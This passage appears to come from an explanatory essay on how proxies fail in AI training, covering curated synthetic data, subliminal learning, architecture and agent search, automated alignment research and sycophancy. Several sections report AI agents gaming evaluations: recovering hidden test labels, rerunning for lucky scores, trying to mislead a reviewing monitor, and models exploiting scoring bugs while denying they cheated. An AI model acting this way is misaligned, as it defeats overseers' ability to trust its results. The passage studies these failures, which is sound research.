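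Exact ties are rare in practice. A test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, illustrates this. In each round, a generator made 50,000 images and a simulated curator kept 2,500. When the curator favored airplanes, the generator ended up producing almost nothing else. The classes also became steadily more unequal when the curator favored images that a classifier could label confidently, a criterion that sounds neutral between classes.

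Mixing in real data limits the drift. Suppose users choose between two answers and, when only one is encouraging, pick it nine times in ten. If the model trains only on the chosen answers, the encouraging share rises from 50% to 70%, 87% and 96% over three rounds. If two-thirds of each round's data are the original half-and-half answers, the share settles at about 60%. Ferbach and colleagues prove a general bound for when users choose among K answers and curated data make up less than 1/K of the total. If λ is the ratio of curated to real data, the model's KL divergence from the real data never exceeds −log(1 − λ(K − 1)). The bound is loose. In this example it is 0.69, while the actual divergence is about 0.02. If the original human answers were too encouraging, however, mixing them in would preserve that fault.

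Another way to keep variety is to use several curators with different tastes. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proves that under certain conditions the model then settles on a stable mixture of the outputs that different reward functions favor, even without real data.

### Hostile curators and neighboring models

The discussion so far has assumed that curators express their real preferences. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) add malicious users, whom a competitor might recruit to spoil a rival's model. Wei and Zhang show that the reward for genuine users still rises if the two groups' preferences are positively correlated, but that this is no longer guaranteed if the correlation is negative.

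In a CIFAR-10 test, genuine users preferred some classes to others, and an attacker reversed 20% of the recorded preferences. When the attacker chose which preferences to reverse at random, the generator still produced a fair number of images from the favorite classes. When an algorithm chose the most damaging reversals, the generator produced mainly the least favored classes. Both attacks reversed the same number of preferences, so the harm came from errors in a consistent direction. Adding real data moved the output back toward the real mix of classes but not toward what users wanted.

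Models can also disturb each other without an attacker, because the output of one ends up in the training data of another. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, trained two image generators side by side, one for users who liked warm colors and one for users who liked cool colors. They raised the curated share of the first model's data from 50% to 60%. The extra curation made that model better at pleasing its own users when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model, but worse when the share was larger.

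The conflicting tastes explain much of this, because some of the added "human-curated" images suited the wrong users. A developer who buys more curated data therefore needs to know which model produced it and whose preferences selected it. The experiment used two opposite tastes, and models built for similar users would presumably interfere with each other less.

### Traits that pass through the filter

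All of these filters select outputs by their content. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a case where the content seems to be irrelevant, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except correctly formatted numbers. They then trained a "student", which started from the same base model as the teacher, on about 10,000 of the filtered sequences, and it became more likely to name the cat as its favorite animal.

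Training pushes the student to imitate the teacher's small numerical habits. If the two models started with the same weights, the changes that reproduce those habits can also give the student the teacher's preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes an earlier finding that the transfer depends on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. Hiding those positions from the student mostly removes the effect.

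Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning matters for real training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a low-compute training method that adjusts a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. In one test, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it did so in 20.8% of answers with a small add-on, 50.4% with a medium one and 22.0% with a large one. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also fell to 12.9% when they tested the medium version without the standard system prompt used in training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a rival explanation, that the student learns an internal direction that steers its behavior.

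Even a fragile effect can last through several generations. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to love owls and passed the trait down a line of ten models. Each was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on its predecessor's filtered numbers. The first teacher mentioned owls in every test answer. The share fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the untreated model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. Removing the system prompt brought the tenth generation's rate to zero, but the researchers could still detect the trait in the model's internal activity. They chose two of their three starting teachers because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter, so these rates may not be typical.

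A judge's hidden preference can also reach a model through scores alone, without any text written by the judge. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small models write invented words or numbers, which a judge with a favorite animal scored. They compared pairs of runs whose judges favored different animals. In 17 of 48 experimental settings, the model's preferences moved detectably toward its own judge's animal. The shifts were small. A fairly typical one changed the odds between two animals' names by about 7%, and in several settings the model's answers did not change.

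Using unrelated models may be the most practical protection. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge and student came from different model families. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits can still pass between different models when the training prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

### When the generator and the judge are related

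Unlike subliminal learning, which changes the model itself, preference leakage distorts a model's test, because the judge is related to the model that generated the training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) distinguish three such relations: the generator and the judge may be the same model, one may descend from the other, or both may belong to the same family.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, and the three large models then judged the copies against one another. The leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student (a copy trained on its answers) exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If a student wins 60% of comparisons when its teacher judges and 40% when the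 other model judges, the average is 50%, and the score is 10/50, or 20%. The table gives the average score for the two students in each pair over two benchmarks.

| Models that generated and judged | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score measures only differences between two judges, so the near-zero results for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 could mean that neither favored its own student or that both favored the same style. Leakage increased with the share of synthetic data in training and was worst in the smallest students, perhaps because they learn a teacher's formatting more easily than its skill.

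In preference leakage, a judge favors another model that has learned to write like it, whereas in self-preference it favors its own writing. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) treats leakage as a flaw in the experimental design and recommends strictly separating training signals from evaluation signals. If the same judge filters the data and later helps decide on the release, its biases affect both the training data and the release decision.

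### Why filtered data often works

An obvious objection to all this is that filtered synthetic data plainly works. Developers have used it to make large gains in mathematics and programming. Li, Sun and Deng explain the successes by whether anything from outside the model enters the cycle. In words, their bound for one round is

information about the task in the new model ≤ information in the old model + what an external signal adds

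The signal could be a proof checker, the result of running a program, or a judge that does not change with the model. Without such a signal, the last term is zero, and by the data processing inequality the model can at best keep what it knows. They give an example from their own work, in which a judge inferred its own grading criteria and trained repeatedly on its own verdicts. It accepted fewer answers each round until it rejected almost all of them, although the answers had not changed.

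Terminal tasks, in which an agent works by typing commands into a computer, are a good example of where an external signal is available. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) starts with tasks that already work. A model lengthens the solution and rewrites the instructions and the checking program to match, and the system runs the result in a fresh sandbox. This run is an external signal because the model cannot make a broken solution run. Tasks that pass become the starting points for longer ones. Reinforcement learning on these tasks raised a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on Terminal-Bench 2, a separate benchmark, from about 41% to 49.4%.

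An external signal is necessary but not sufficient for lasting improvement. The judge that accepted reserves of 4.5 to 8.5 months was external and never changed. It carried information, since it first cut the error from 1 month to 0.03, but it then pushed the error back up to half a month. Li, Sun and Deng stress that the signal must be stable. Stability keeps the judge from drifting, but a stable judge also repeats the same mistake in every round. The long-run result depends on whether the filter favors the same outputs as H. With a proof checker and a correctly stated theorem, the two sets of outputs are nearly the same. For advice about a restaurant, a developer has no comparable check to run before each round of training.

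## Automated search for architectures and training methods

An automated search can select a model's architecture or training method. To score a candidate accurately, the search has to train a full-size model and test it. This takes a lot of compute, so most searches use proxies that require less.

### Stand-ins for a full training run

Neural architecture search automates the choice of a network's layers and how they connect. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) describes the aim as maximizing a performance measure, such as accuracy on unseen data, and lists several ways to estimate that measure with less computation. One is to train each candidate briefly and extrapolate its learning curve. Another is weight sharing, in which researchers train one large network that contains every candidate as a part, then test each candidate using the large network's weights. The selected network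 is often small, and researchers then scale it up, as *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) notes.

When a search uses short runs of small models, the chain is

H → accuracy of the full-size model → accuracy of a small model after a short run

Kendall's tau is a common measure of how well the second link preserves the candidates' order. It is the share of pairs that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.6 means the scores agree on 80% of pairs. In the Gaussian case, tau corresponds to a correlation of sin(πτ/2), so a tau of 0.6 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81.

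*Rankitect* (2023), which describes a search system at Meta, compares weight sharing and short independent runs as proxies for training on 28 billion examples. Weight sharing ranked the candidates better at first, but the short runs overtook it after about 200 million examples. The paper recommends weight sharing only where speed matters and a tau of about 0.6 is good enough. *An Analysis of Super-Net Heuristics in Weight-Sharing NAS* (2021) compared the accuracy of the shared network with the quality of the architecture the search finally chose. The correlation was low on two of three standard sets of architectures and 0.52 on the third.

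The proxies that need the least compute score a network without training it. The method in *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* (2025) takes about two seconds per architecture. The 2023 survey *Neural Architecture Search* reports that counting a network's parameters or operations is surprisingly competitive with the leading methods of this kind. Some of those methods may therefore measure little more than network size.

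Even a perfect estimate of validation accuracy (accuracy on data kept out of training) would not measure other important properties, such as memory use or whether an assistant gives frank advice. Ignoring frankness is probably a minor problem when the search chooses architectures, because frankness depends much more on training data than on how layers connect. It is a more serious problem when the search chooses training methods.

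### Architecture search by agents

Older search methods select from a fixed set of designs, while language-model agents can write new ones. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, describe ASI-Arch, in which agents propose an architecture, write its code, train it, and use the results to propose another. They applied it to linear attention, a family of designs whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. The baseline was DeltaNet, an existing design of this type.

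A language-model judge supplies a third of each design's score:

fitness = ⅓ × [σ(improvement in loss) + σ(improvement on benchmarks) + judge's score]

Here σ is an S-shaped function that compresses large improvements. The judge rates complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty. After about 900 of the 1,773 experiments, loss and benchmark results were still improving, but the compression made those improvements count for less, so the judge's relative influence grew. Xu and colleagues intended this shift. The judge's scores rose steadily to the end, which they regard as evidence that the design worked, but a search that was exploiting the judge's biases would produce the same curve.

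They also discarded any design whose training loss was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because they assumed the model had access to the words it was supposed to predict. This is a simple defense against extremal Goodhart, although it would also reject a real improvement of that size.

The search trained models with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of them beat DeltaNet on both the measured and the judged parts of the score. The researchers retrained about 150 designs at 340 million parameters and five at 1.3 billion. On average, the five beat DeltaNet by 0.77 points on the benchmarks used during the search and by 0.29 on six new ones. The design with the best overall average gained 1.52 points on the old benchmarks and 0.25 on the new. Selection may explain part of this gap, but scores on the new benchmarks may also be harder to improve. Mamba2, a human design that the search did not select,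 gained 0.71 points on the old benchmarks and lost 0.13 on the new.

The five finalists also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. The search's only automatic speed check stopped runs that were more than twice as slow as the baseline. It otherwise relied mostly on the judge to assess efficiency.

Later systems differ on whether to use a judge. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) keeps one in its score. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) uses only measured loss, reasoning accuracy and retrieval of information from a long text. This avoids a judge's errors but ignores anything the three measurements miss.

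### Searches that rewrite programs

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, applies the same approach to any problem for which a user can write a program that scores solutions. Language models propose changes to a piece of code, the scoring program tests each version, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The system works well when the scoring program measures almost exactly what the user wants. For example, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, and a computer can verify the procedure and count the multiplications. Users can add scores from a language model for qualities that are harder to define in code, such as simplicity.

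Programs can exploit gaps in the scoring program to get higher scores. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes "meaningless progress", in which the score rises through exploiting the evaluator or by chance. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) adds a verifier, a second agent that reviews programs and rejects those that exploit the scoring.

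AIDE², from the company Weco AI, searches for better research agents. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two levels of search. At the lower level, an agent improves code for a task, guided by a public score. At the upper level, or "outer loop", another agent rewrites the lower agent's own program, which controls what it tries next and what it remembers. The system keeps a rewrite only if it raises the lower agent's average score on hidden data. People still chose the tasks and the scoring.

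AIDE² tested 99 rewrites in eight days and accepted seven, raising the hidden score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the staff's agent on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the search.

The two scores discourage one kind of gaming, because an agent that raises only the public score gains nothing on the hidden one. Srikanth and colleagues checked for gaming on programs for graphics chips, a type of task not used in the search. They counted reward hacking when a program improved the agent's isolated speed test without a matching improvement in real training runs. The rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last, compared with 39% for the staff's agent. With 38 test cases, the last agent reward-hacked in only three fewer cases than the staff's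 agent. The fall from the first agent to the last is about two standard errors if the cases are independent. Weco's first report, in July 2026, gave 63% and 34% for the first and last agents, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026).

The hidden score is hidden only from the lower agent. The upper search uses it to select rewrites, so the score is also a proxy under optimization pressure, and the results on outside benchmarks are better evidence than the rise to 0.778. The lower agent's code could also affect how the hidden scoring ran. One task's scoring script crashed whenever any test failed, and an accepted rewrite included a patch that prevented the crash. The patch fixed a real fault, but the same access could in principle have let a rewrite inflate its score.

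### Selection on noise

Regressional Goodhart inflates the winner's score even in a search with no loopholes. If 150 methods are equally good and their scores have independent errors that follow a bell curve, the highest score will on average be about 2.65 standard errors above the true value. On a benchmark of 200 questions, a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so the winner's score would be about 9 points too high on average. With 1,773 candidates, the number of experiments in ASI-Arch, it would be 3.4 standard errors too high on average.

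Real methods differ in quality. If true quality also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation τ, and the noise has standard deviation s, then the winner of 150 is on average better than a typical method by

2.65 × τ² / √(τ² + s²)

and its score overstates its quality by

2.65 × s² / √(τ² + s²)

The table gives both in units of s.

| Spread of true quality, compared with the noise | Winner's apparent lead over the average | Real lead | Luck |
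|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.65 | 0 | 2.65 |
| Equal | 3.74 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| Twice as large | 5.92 | 4.74 | 1.18 |

Selecting the candidate with the top score does no harm here, but reporting that score as the candidate's quality is a mistake. Retraining the candidate and testing it on new questions gives an unbiased estimate of its quality, as long as the developer doesn't respond to a disappointing result by trying the runner-up on the same questions.

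Noise does more damage when a search builds on its winners. If AIDE² accepts a rewrite because of a lucky score, later rewrites start from it and must beat the inflated score to replace it. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single false acceptance can derail the search. Noise also kept them from learning whether a discovered agent would run the upper search better than the staff's agent. After three runs with each, the average hidden scores were 0.780 and 0.782.

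### A weak model teaching a strong one

Anthropic has tested automated search on alignment research, which tries to make models behave as people intend. The first study, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, concerned a future in which people must supervise models more capable than themselves. Its miniature version replaced the people with a weak model. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters labeled training data for one with 4 billion, and the goal was to get the strong model to perform as if it had learned from correct labels. The measure was the performance gap recovered:

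(strong student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 of it within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favors the agents because they could invent methods, while the researchers only tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit predictions to the scoring service as often as they liked, so the 0.97 includes some selection on the test data.

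The agents also gamed the evaluation in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They found patterns in the data that revealed the right label without help from the weak teacher, retrained with different random seeds and kept the luckiest result, and recovered some hidden test labels from changes in the score. On the coding dataset, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge. This produced accurate labels, but the researchers learned nothing from it about how a weak teacher can supervise a strong student.

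Fixing these problems one at a time led to new ones. Capping submissions worked only when the cap was very tight, around ten in hundreds of hours of search. Test data from other sources did not reliably expose the shortcuts. On math and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the dataset also did well on the out-of-distribution tests, presumably because those tests contained the same patterns.

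Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' ideas on new problems. The best one, discovered on chat data, also worked on math and coding. The other worked on math but failed on coding, where it relied on predictions the strong model made badly. They also tried one of the leading ideas, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap, with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production training system. The gain was only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they drew too weak a signal from the larger model and think a richer way of questioning it might have worked. As it stands, the result is evidence that an agent can do very well on a small stand-in without improving the system the developer cares about.

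### Ten alignment failures, link by link

Anthropic's second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), gave agents problems closer to everyday safety training. It covered ten failures that are widely studied and plausible in a released model: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that would reduce it in a small open-weight model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents proposed 1,601 methods across all runs.

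The chain that the agents optimized has three links:

H → written definition of the failure → benchmark scores → combined score

People wrote the definitions. Deception, for example, is defined as stating, under pressure, something the model knows to be false. This doesn't cover misleading a user with carefully chosen true statements, so a method could leave that behavior unchanged and still get a perfect score.

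People also chose the benchmarks, three to five for each failure, after reading roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark. Some benchmarks use fixed rules for scoring and others use a judge. To test how much it matters to use several benchmarks, Chen and colleagues had one group of agents optimize a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The agents' best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. It closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%).

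Three groups of agents each optimized for a single jailbreak benchmark. An agent's best method typically closed 69% of the gap on the target benchmark in one group, 24% in another and 79% in the third. But when the researchers tested each group's winning method on three related benchmarks that the group had not seen, the average change was close to zero.

The last link combines the benchmarks. For each one, the evaluator computes the share of the gap that the method closes:

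(new score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score)

It then takes the geometric mean. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third, the ordinary average is 0.33 but the geometric mean is zero. This removes the incentive to specialize in one benchmark, but it doesn't correct for a flaw that all the benchmarks share.

### Gains beyond the combined score

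For each failure, the researchers kept one benchmark secret from the agents. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this held-out benchmark for all ten failures, which is much stronger evidence than the combined score. Some held-out benchmarks differed more than others from the ones the agents used. The one for hallucination was a separate dataset, while the one for power seeking was a set of unseen games from a benchmark the agents were already optimizing.

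From the leading methods for each failure, the researchers then chose the one with the best held-out score and applied it to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, where the gains persisted. They also tested it with Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios meant to provoke the failure and a judge scores the worst behavior from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length. No step in this experiment had used Petri scores to select methods, so the test was fair, although the agents, the auditor and the judge were all Claude models and may share blind spots.

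For two failures, the researchers also audited methods from further down the leaderboard. Lower scores are safer.

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. Beyond that point, a higher combined score hardly changed the audit result. Selection on noise could explain this, since luck accounts for more of the differences near the top when many methods are similar. The methods were often similar; on sycophancy, for instance, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Overfitting to the benchmarks could also produce this pattern. Chen and colleagues say that four methods per failure are too few to tell whether the gains really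 flatten.

They also compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. However, the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is inflated because it was the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

### Cheating by the agents

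A monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8 checked each method's code before training, and a second monitoring system later examined the agents' full records, including their written reasoning. The second system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance, which is deliberate selection on noise. In ten, it had imitated a benchmark's format in the training data, and in eight, it had tried to mislead the reviewing model. Some cases fit more than one category. Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None of the flagged methods became a reported result.

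The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor recognized. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a model more strongly disposed to seek reward might try harder. Honest methods can also exploit a benchmark. The agents that optimized a single jailbreak benchmark were following their instructions, but most of their apparent progress did not generalize.

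### What the gates let through

A method could make a model safer by making it less capable, so every method also had to pass a capability gate. The evaluator tested general knowledge, grade-school math and instruction following. It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on at least one of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

This rule misses substantial losses. On the 200-prompt instruction-following test, the winning methods made all ten models worse. For five of the failures the drop was between 9.5 and 12.0 points, and on the math test the method for reward hacking lost 10.0 points, yet all of these passed. If a model follows instructions on 70% of prompts, each confidence interval extends about 6.3 points in either direction, so two intervals stop overlapping only after a drop of nearly 13 points. A standard test of the difference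 between the two scores would detect a drop of about 9. It is also hard to attribute all ten declines to chance, although some of the runs shared the same untrained model. The researchers acknowledge that the gate can rule out a collapse but can't show that capability is unchanged.

A model can also look safe simply by refusing more requests. To guard against this, the researchers added a separate gate for excessive refusal in some experiments, including two week-long runs on larger models in which the agents tried to reduce ten failures at once. In the run on GLM-4, a 32-billion-parameter model, the best method that passed scored 21.61. A score of 20 can mean that all ten failures improved by about a fifth of the possible amount. Another method scored 48.02 and did better on nine of the ten failures, but it failed the gate because the model refused too many harmless requests. Every method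 that scored between these two failed the same gate.

The refusal gate prevented a large error that the safety score would have rewarded. It also determined where the search ended. The winning method's refusal rating was 1.047, with a confidence interval from 1.024 to 1.071, and the gate required the lower bound to be no higher than 1.024. A strong search tends to push results to the limit a gate sets, so the exact position of that limit can matter as much as the score. However, people can write gates only for side effects they have thought of.

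### When the audit becomes the target

In the week-long runs, the agents optimized Petri's scores directly, so Petri was no longer an independent check. The runs used Petri as the target because a single audit covers all ten failures, while scoring them with public benchmarks would have taken 30 to 50 evaluations for each trained model.

In the study's most ambitious experiment, which also used Petri as the target, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This version had received some initial safety training but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method, and it had to reduce all ten failures together without making any significantly worse. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used roughly 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets, and the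 resulting model scored 65% for alignment on Petri. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after its full alignment training.

Coming this close to the released model with so little data is notable, but the seven-point gap probably understates the real difference. The 65% is the highest of more than 50 scores on the audit that guided the search, while Anthropic did not choose the released model from among those candidates. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 also score similarly, at 156 and 158, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The experiment therefore did not involve a much weaker model improving a stronger one.

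Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer might well do afterward. Their conclusions cover only failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, so it remains unclear whether such research can be trusted on tasks that people cannot check.

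## Sycophancy and reward hacking as failures at different links

Sycophancy and reward hacking were two of the ten failures in Anthropic's August 2026 study. Both raise a model's score without improving its work, but they often enter a proxy chain at different links.

Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. If raters prefer a flattering answer to the restaurant question, a reward model that copies them perfectly will reward flattery, and the policy will learn to flatter even though every step after the ratings worked as intended. Reward hacking, in its clearest form, exploits a flaw that a later step added. For example, a coding agent can pass the verifier by rewriting the tests, but a person who saw what it had done would not count the task as finished.

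The final score contains the raters' error and any error added by later links, much as a training judge's score contains the gold judge's error and its own copying error. A developer can often tell which error a policy is exploiting by showing its outputs to the original raters, under the original instructions. If the raters prefer these outputs to honest alternatives, the policy is exploiting the raters' error, and if they reject them, it is exploiting an error from a later link. Raters would clearly reject many coding hacks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI evaluation group METR, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code but disavowed cheating when asked about it.

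Some writers use "reward hacking" to cover sycophancy too. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, lists both user ratings and unit tests as proxies that AI systems learn to hack. That usage is reasonable, since flattery also exploits a proxy, but it makes it harder to see which link needs repair. Better raters would reduce flattery, and locking the test files would reduce test rewriting, but neither fix would help with the other problem.

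### Padding and persuasive mistakes

Padding can involve both errors. Suppose the best answer to a question has 200 words. Raters slightly prefer 400 words because they take length as a sign of effort, and the reward model has learned to score longer answers higher at any length.

| Length of answer | Score under H | Raters' score | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 8 | 7 | 7 |
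| 400 words | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 1,000 words | 4 | 5 | 10 |

While training lengthens the answers from 200 to 400 words, the policy is following the raters' preferences. Between 400 and 1,000 words, it is exploiting the reward model, and the raters would object to the extra length. A developer who shows raters only the 400-word answers would wrongly conclude that the ratings explain the whole problem.

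The diagnosis is harder if the judge has a bias toward long answers that didn't come from the ratings. If the raters also like moderate padding, they would approve of the policy's answers, which suggests that the ratings are at fault. But the judge would still reward padding even if the developer then trained the raters to penalize it. Either flaw alone is enough to produce padding, so the developer has to fix both.

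Raters may also pick a confident, persuasive falsehood simply because they can't check the facts, even if they don't like flattery. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* with 266 misconceptions. For each one, they prepared both an explained correction and a persuasive answer that agreed with the mistake. They used a reward model to choose the persuasive answer from 4,096 attempts, so it resembled what a heavily optimized policy might write.

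Five crowdworkers compared each pair without internet access. They did not hold the misconception themselves, so the wrong answer did not flatter them. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The reward model used to train Claude 2 showed a similar pattern, and on the hardest misconceptions it scored the wrong answer higher 45% of the time.

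These errors belong to the first link, since the reward model had the same weakness as the people. Giving raters sources or more time might help here, whereas the remedy for flattery, telling them to resist compliments, would not. A second result is harder to assign to a link. When the correction came without an explanation, the reward model preferred the wrong answer 95% of the time. The crowdworkers never saw that comparison, so it isn't clear whether people would have made the same choice.

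Selecting answers with such a reward model removes fewer falsehoods than it should. Sharma and colleagues had a deliberately sycophantic model write 4,096 answers to each misconception. Claude 2's reward model picked a sycophantic answer for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions. A perfect scorer would have picked one for about 25%, presumably because few or no truthful answers were available for those.

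### How a slight preference grows

Earlier writers had suggested that human ratings cause sycophancy, but most later work on the question grew out of the study by Sharma and colleagues. The study starts by showing that sycophancy was widespread. Five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

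They then looked for the cause of sycophancy in the ratings. GPT-4 labeled 15,000 pairs of answers from one of Anthropic's preference datasets, HH-RLHF, on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They used a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these labels. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although raters also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

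As in the restaurant example, a weaker KL penalty enlarges a preference, so even six points can matter. If raters choose the agreeing answer 56% of the time, a policy that starts by agreeing half the time ends up agreeing 56% of the time with β = 1 and 92% of the time with β = 0.1.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general rule. Let p be the share of the starting policy's answers that agree with a user's false belief, and give an answer with reward r the weight e^(r/β). Training changes the share of agreeing answers by

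p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/m

where m₁ is the average weight of the agreeing answers, m₀ that of the other answers, and m the average over all of them. Sycophancy therefore grows exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Under light pressure, this just means that agreeing answers get a higher reward on average. If the starting policy is already confident and almost always corrects the user, p(1 − p) is close to zero and training has little to amplify.

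Under heavy optimization pressure, a behavior can become more common even if its average reward is lower. Suppose honest answers always score 0. Nine out of ten agreeing answers are clumsy and score −1, and the tenth is persuasive and scores 2, so agreeing answers average −0.7. If the policy starts by agreeing half the time, training with β = 2 lowers that to 45%. Training with β = 0.5 raises it to 85%, because it greatly increases the share of persuasive answers.

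The same reward model can reduce sycophancy in one setting and increase it in another. Sharma and colleagues found such mixed effects. When they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two kinds of sycophancy declined. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, two kinds increased, including one that had declined under selection. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed to it.

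Shapira and colleagues also give a reason to treat the two failures separately. They regard any tilt toward bad answers as a mistake in the specification when the reward checks correctness directly, as a proof checker does. When the reward comes from human preferences, they see a systematic tilt as reflecting what the raters favored.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The update had passed most of the company's checks. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes this behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback.

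A second, longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. OpenAI combines several reward signals for such things as whether answers are correct, whether they follow the Model Spec and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

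Giving a useful signal more weight can lead the combined score to favor flattery. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score it 2 points above. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 points higher, even though neither signal has changed and the ratings may still catch many real faults.

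OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good:

- The offline evaluations, which use fixed datasets to test such things as math, coding and personality, gave generally good results. None of those used for release decisions tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it.
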